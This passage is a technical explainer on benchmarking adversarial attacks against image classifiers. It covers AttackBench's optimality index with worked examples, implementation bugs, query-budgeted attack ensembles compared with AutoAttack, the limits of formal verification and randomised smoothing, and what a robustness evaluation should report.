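AttackBench scores attacks by the distances they find. For fixed-budget attacks, it searches for the smallest ε that works on each image, first by doubling or halving ε and then by bisection, all within the same 2,000 queries. It also builds an ideal attack by taking the shortest distance that any attack in the pool found for each image. The optimality index is

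optimality = (ρ₀·ε₀ − A) / (ρ₀·ε₀ − A*)

Here ρ₀ is the clean accuracy, and ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the ideal attack breaks every image. A is the area under the attack's curve of robust accuracy against ε, from 0 to ε₀, and A* is the same area for the ideal attack. An index of 1 means the attack matched the best known distances.

Suppose a model classifies four images correctly and the pool has two attacks. The distances are in pixel levels, and ε₀ is 10.

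| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Area | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 2 | 5 | 6 | 12 | 5.75 | 94.4% |
| Attack B | 3 | 4 | 9 | 10 | 6.50 | 77.8% |
| Ideal attack | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 5.50 | 100% |

When every image starts out correctly classified, the area equals the average distance, with distances above ε₀ counted as ε₀. Attack A scores (10 − 5.75)/(10 − 5.50) = 94.4%.

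A single very robust image can bring the scores closer together. If the distances for image 4 were 42 and 40 instead of 12 and 10, attack A would score 99.1% and attack B 96.3%, even with the other three images unchanged. Small differences near 100% can therefore hide larger differences at the budgets that matter. The index is also relative to the pool of attacks, so it can't detect crossings that every attack missed.

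Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations on CIFAR-10 and a smaller selection on ImageNet. Under the ℓ∞ norm, targeted APGD scored 97.6% on CIFAR-10, just above the untargeted version at 97.5%, and also led on ImageNet at 99.2%. Under ℓ2, DDN and APGD tied at 92.9% on CIFAR-10, and DDN led on ImageNet. Nearly all the best attacks made no use of the gradient's size, and none of the first-ranked attacks used a fixed step size. Foolbox's version of DeepFool, which stops when it first crosses the decision boundary, scored only 40.6% under ℓ2.

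The implementation mattered as much as the algorithm. Under the ℓ1 norm on CIFAR-10, APGD's original code scored 90.9% and the ART library's version scored about 26%. ART used five random starts by default instead of one, so it used up its queries on restarts before it could try smaller budgets. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, the original APGD scored 39.1% and AdvLib's version scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues point out that the original used CE and AdvLib used DLR. The loss probably doesn't fully explain the gap, because the two versions gave similar results on CIFAR-10.

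They also found bugs. TorchAttacks' DeepFool could crash on certain labels, and one of Foolbox's versions of FMN could crash during projection. Some implementations of FAB and of Carlini and Wagner's attack used two backward passes instead of one because they computed the gradients of two logits separately. An evaluator should therefore test an attack on an undefended model before using it on a defended one.

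### Building a set of attacks for a query budget

No single attack matched the ideal in AttackBench, so combining attacks should give tighter results. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues published a method for choosing the combination. It starts with an empty set. At each step, it either adds a new attack or gives more queries to one already chosen, whichever raises the average optimality most per query. They used 17 models to build sets with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, then tested the sets on 13 other models.

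The table shows on how many of the 13 models each set matched or beat AutoAttack. The last column uses the standard ε for each norm, such as 8/255 for ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10.

| Norm | Optimality, 4,000 queries | Optimality, 12,000 queries | Robust accuracy at the standard ε, 12,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 9 | 10 | 5 |

For ℓ2 attacks at the standard ε, the largest set lowered robust accuracy by 1.5 points more than AutoAttack on average. On one ImageNet model, it lowered robust accuracy from 20.3% to 15.5%. The set with 4,000 queries matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models in this setting, while AutoAttack used up to 7,006 queries.

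For ℓ∞, whether AutoAttack or the new sets do better depends on the measure. AutoAttack was better at the standard ε on eight models and led by an average of 0.2 points over all 13, although it never used more than 6,691 queries. Its optimality scores may also be slightly too low. AutoAttack tests one ε at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten values and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve dips below these lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is, which could matter when the scores differ by a tenth of a point. AutoAttack remains a good choice for a single ε in ℓ∞, but the new sets are better for ℓ2 or for a whole curve.

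Scionis and colleagues found that rankings shift with ε under the ℓ2 norm too, where 17 of the CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places. Rankings also depend on the norm. The model ranked first under ℓ∞ was in the bottom half under each of the other three norms they tested.

They suggest using the smallest set to reject weak defences early. Further queries can only lower a model's curve, so if a new model's curve at 4,000 queries is already below an established model's curve at 12,000, the evaluator can stop. The new model is weaker against these attacks, but this doesn't prove that it is less robust overall, because a better attack might still lower the established model's curve. The pool also contains no gradient-free attacks, so an evaluator who suspects gradient masking still needs Square Attack or a similar attack.

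### What only a proof can settle

Only formal verification, a proof that covers every allowed change, can establish that an image is robust. For a linear classifier, this takes one calculation. In the two-pixel example with ε = 6/255, the margin is lowest where the attack stopped, at pixel values of 126 and 0. It is still positive there, so no attack within that limit could change the predicted class.

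In a deep network, each ReLU that might switch on or off within the allowed set creates two cases. Thirty such ReLUs give up to about a billion combinations, and an exact verifier has to rule out every combination that could contain a crossing. By 2019, exact methods had handled networks with about 100,000 ReLUs, mainly ones trained to make verification easier. A WideResNet-28-10, the architecture of several models in the tables above, has about 2.3 million activation units on a CIFAR-10 image.

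Faster methods compute a guaranteed lower limit on the margin without examining every case, but the limit can be too low. Suppose the margin is 0.5 + a − b, where a and b are two ReLUs that receive the same input, which can range from −1 to 1. The two outputs are always equal, so the margin is always 0.5. A method that bounds each unit separately uses only the fact that both outputs lie between 0 and 1, so it gives a lower limit of −0.5. That limit is too low to prove the image robust, even though it is, so a failed proof, like a failed attack, doesn't show whether an image is robust.

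Randomised smoothing works with much larger networks, including ImageNet classifiers. It averages a network's predictions over many noisy copies of the image. Its guarantee, usually for ℓ2 changes, holds with high probability and covers only the averaged prediction, not the original network used without noise.

Attacks and proofs together give upper and lower bounds on a model's robust accuracy. If a verifier proves 400 of 1,000 images robust and the best attack leaves 560 correctly classified, the true robust accuracy is between 40% and 56%. The 160 images that the attack didn't break and the verifier didn't prove robust remain undecided until a better attack or a better proof settles them.

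### What to report

Someone who wants to repeat or improve on an evaluation needs these details:

- Allowed change: the norm, ε, the pixel range and whether the final images are in whole levels.
- Loss: the formula, its sign, whether it uses logits or probabilities, any rescaling, and the target classes.
- Steps: the number, the size and how it shrinks, any momentum, and the total forward and backward passes per image.
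- Stopping rule: what ends a run, which image the attack returns, and how many failed runs were still improving at the limit.
- Restarts: how many, how the attack chooses the starting points, and whether later runs see only the survivors.
- Results: clean accuracy, the number of images, and robust accuracy after each attack and at several budgets, including one large enough that the attack must succeed.
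- Checks: how many images had zero gradients, and what a gradient-free attack found among the survivors.
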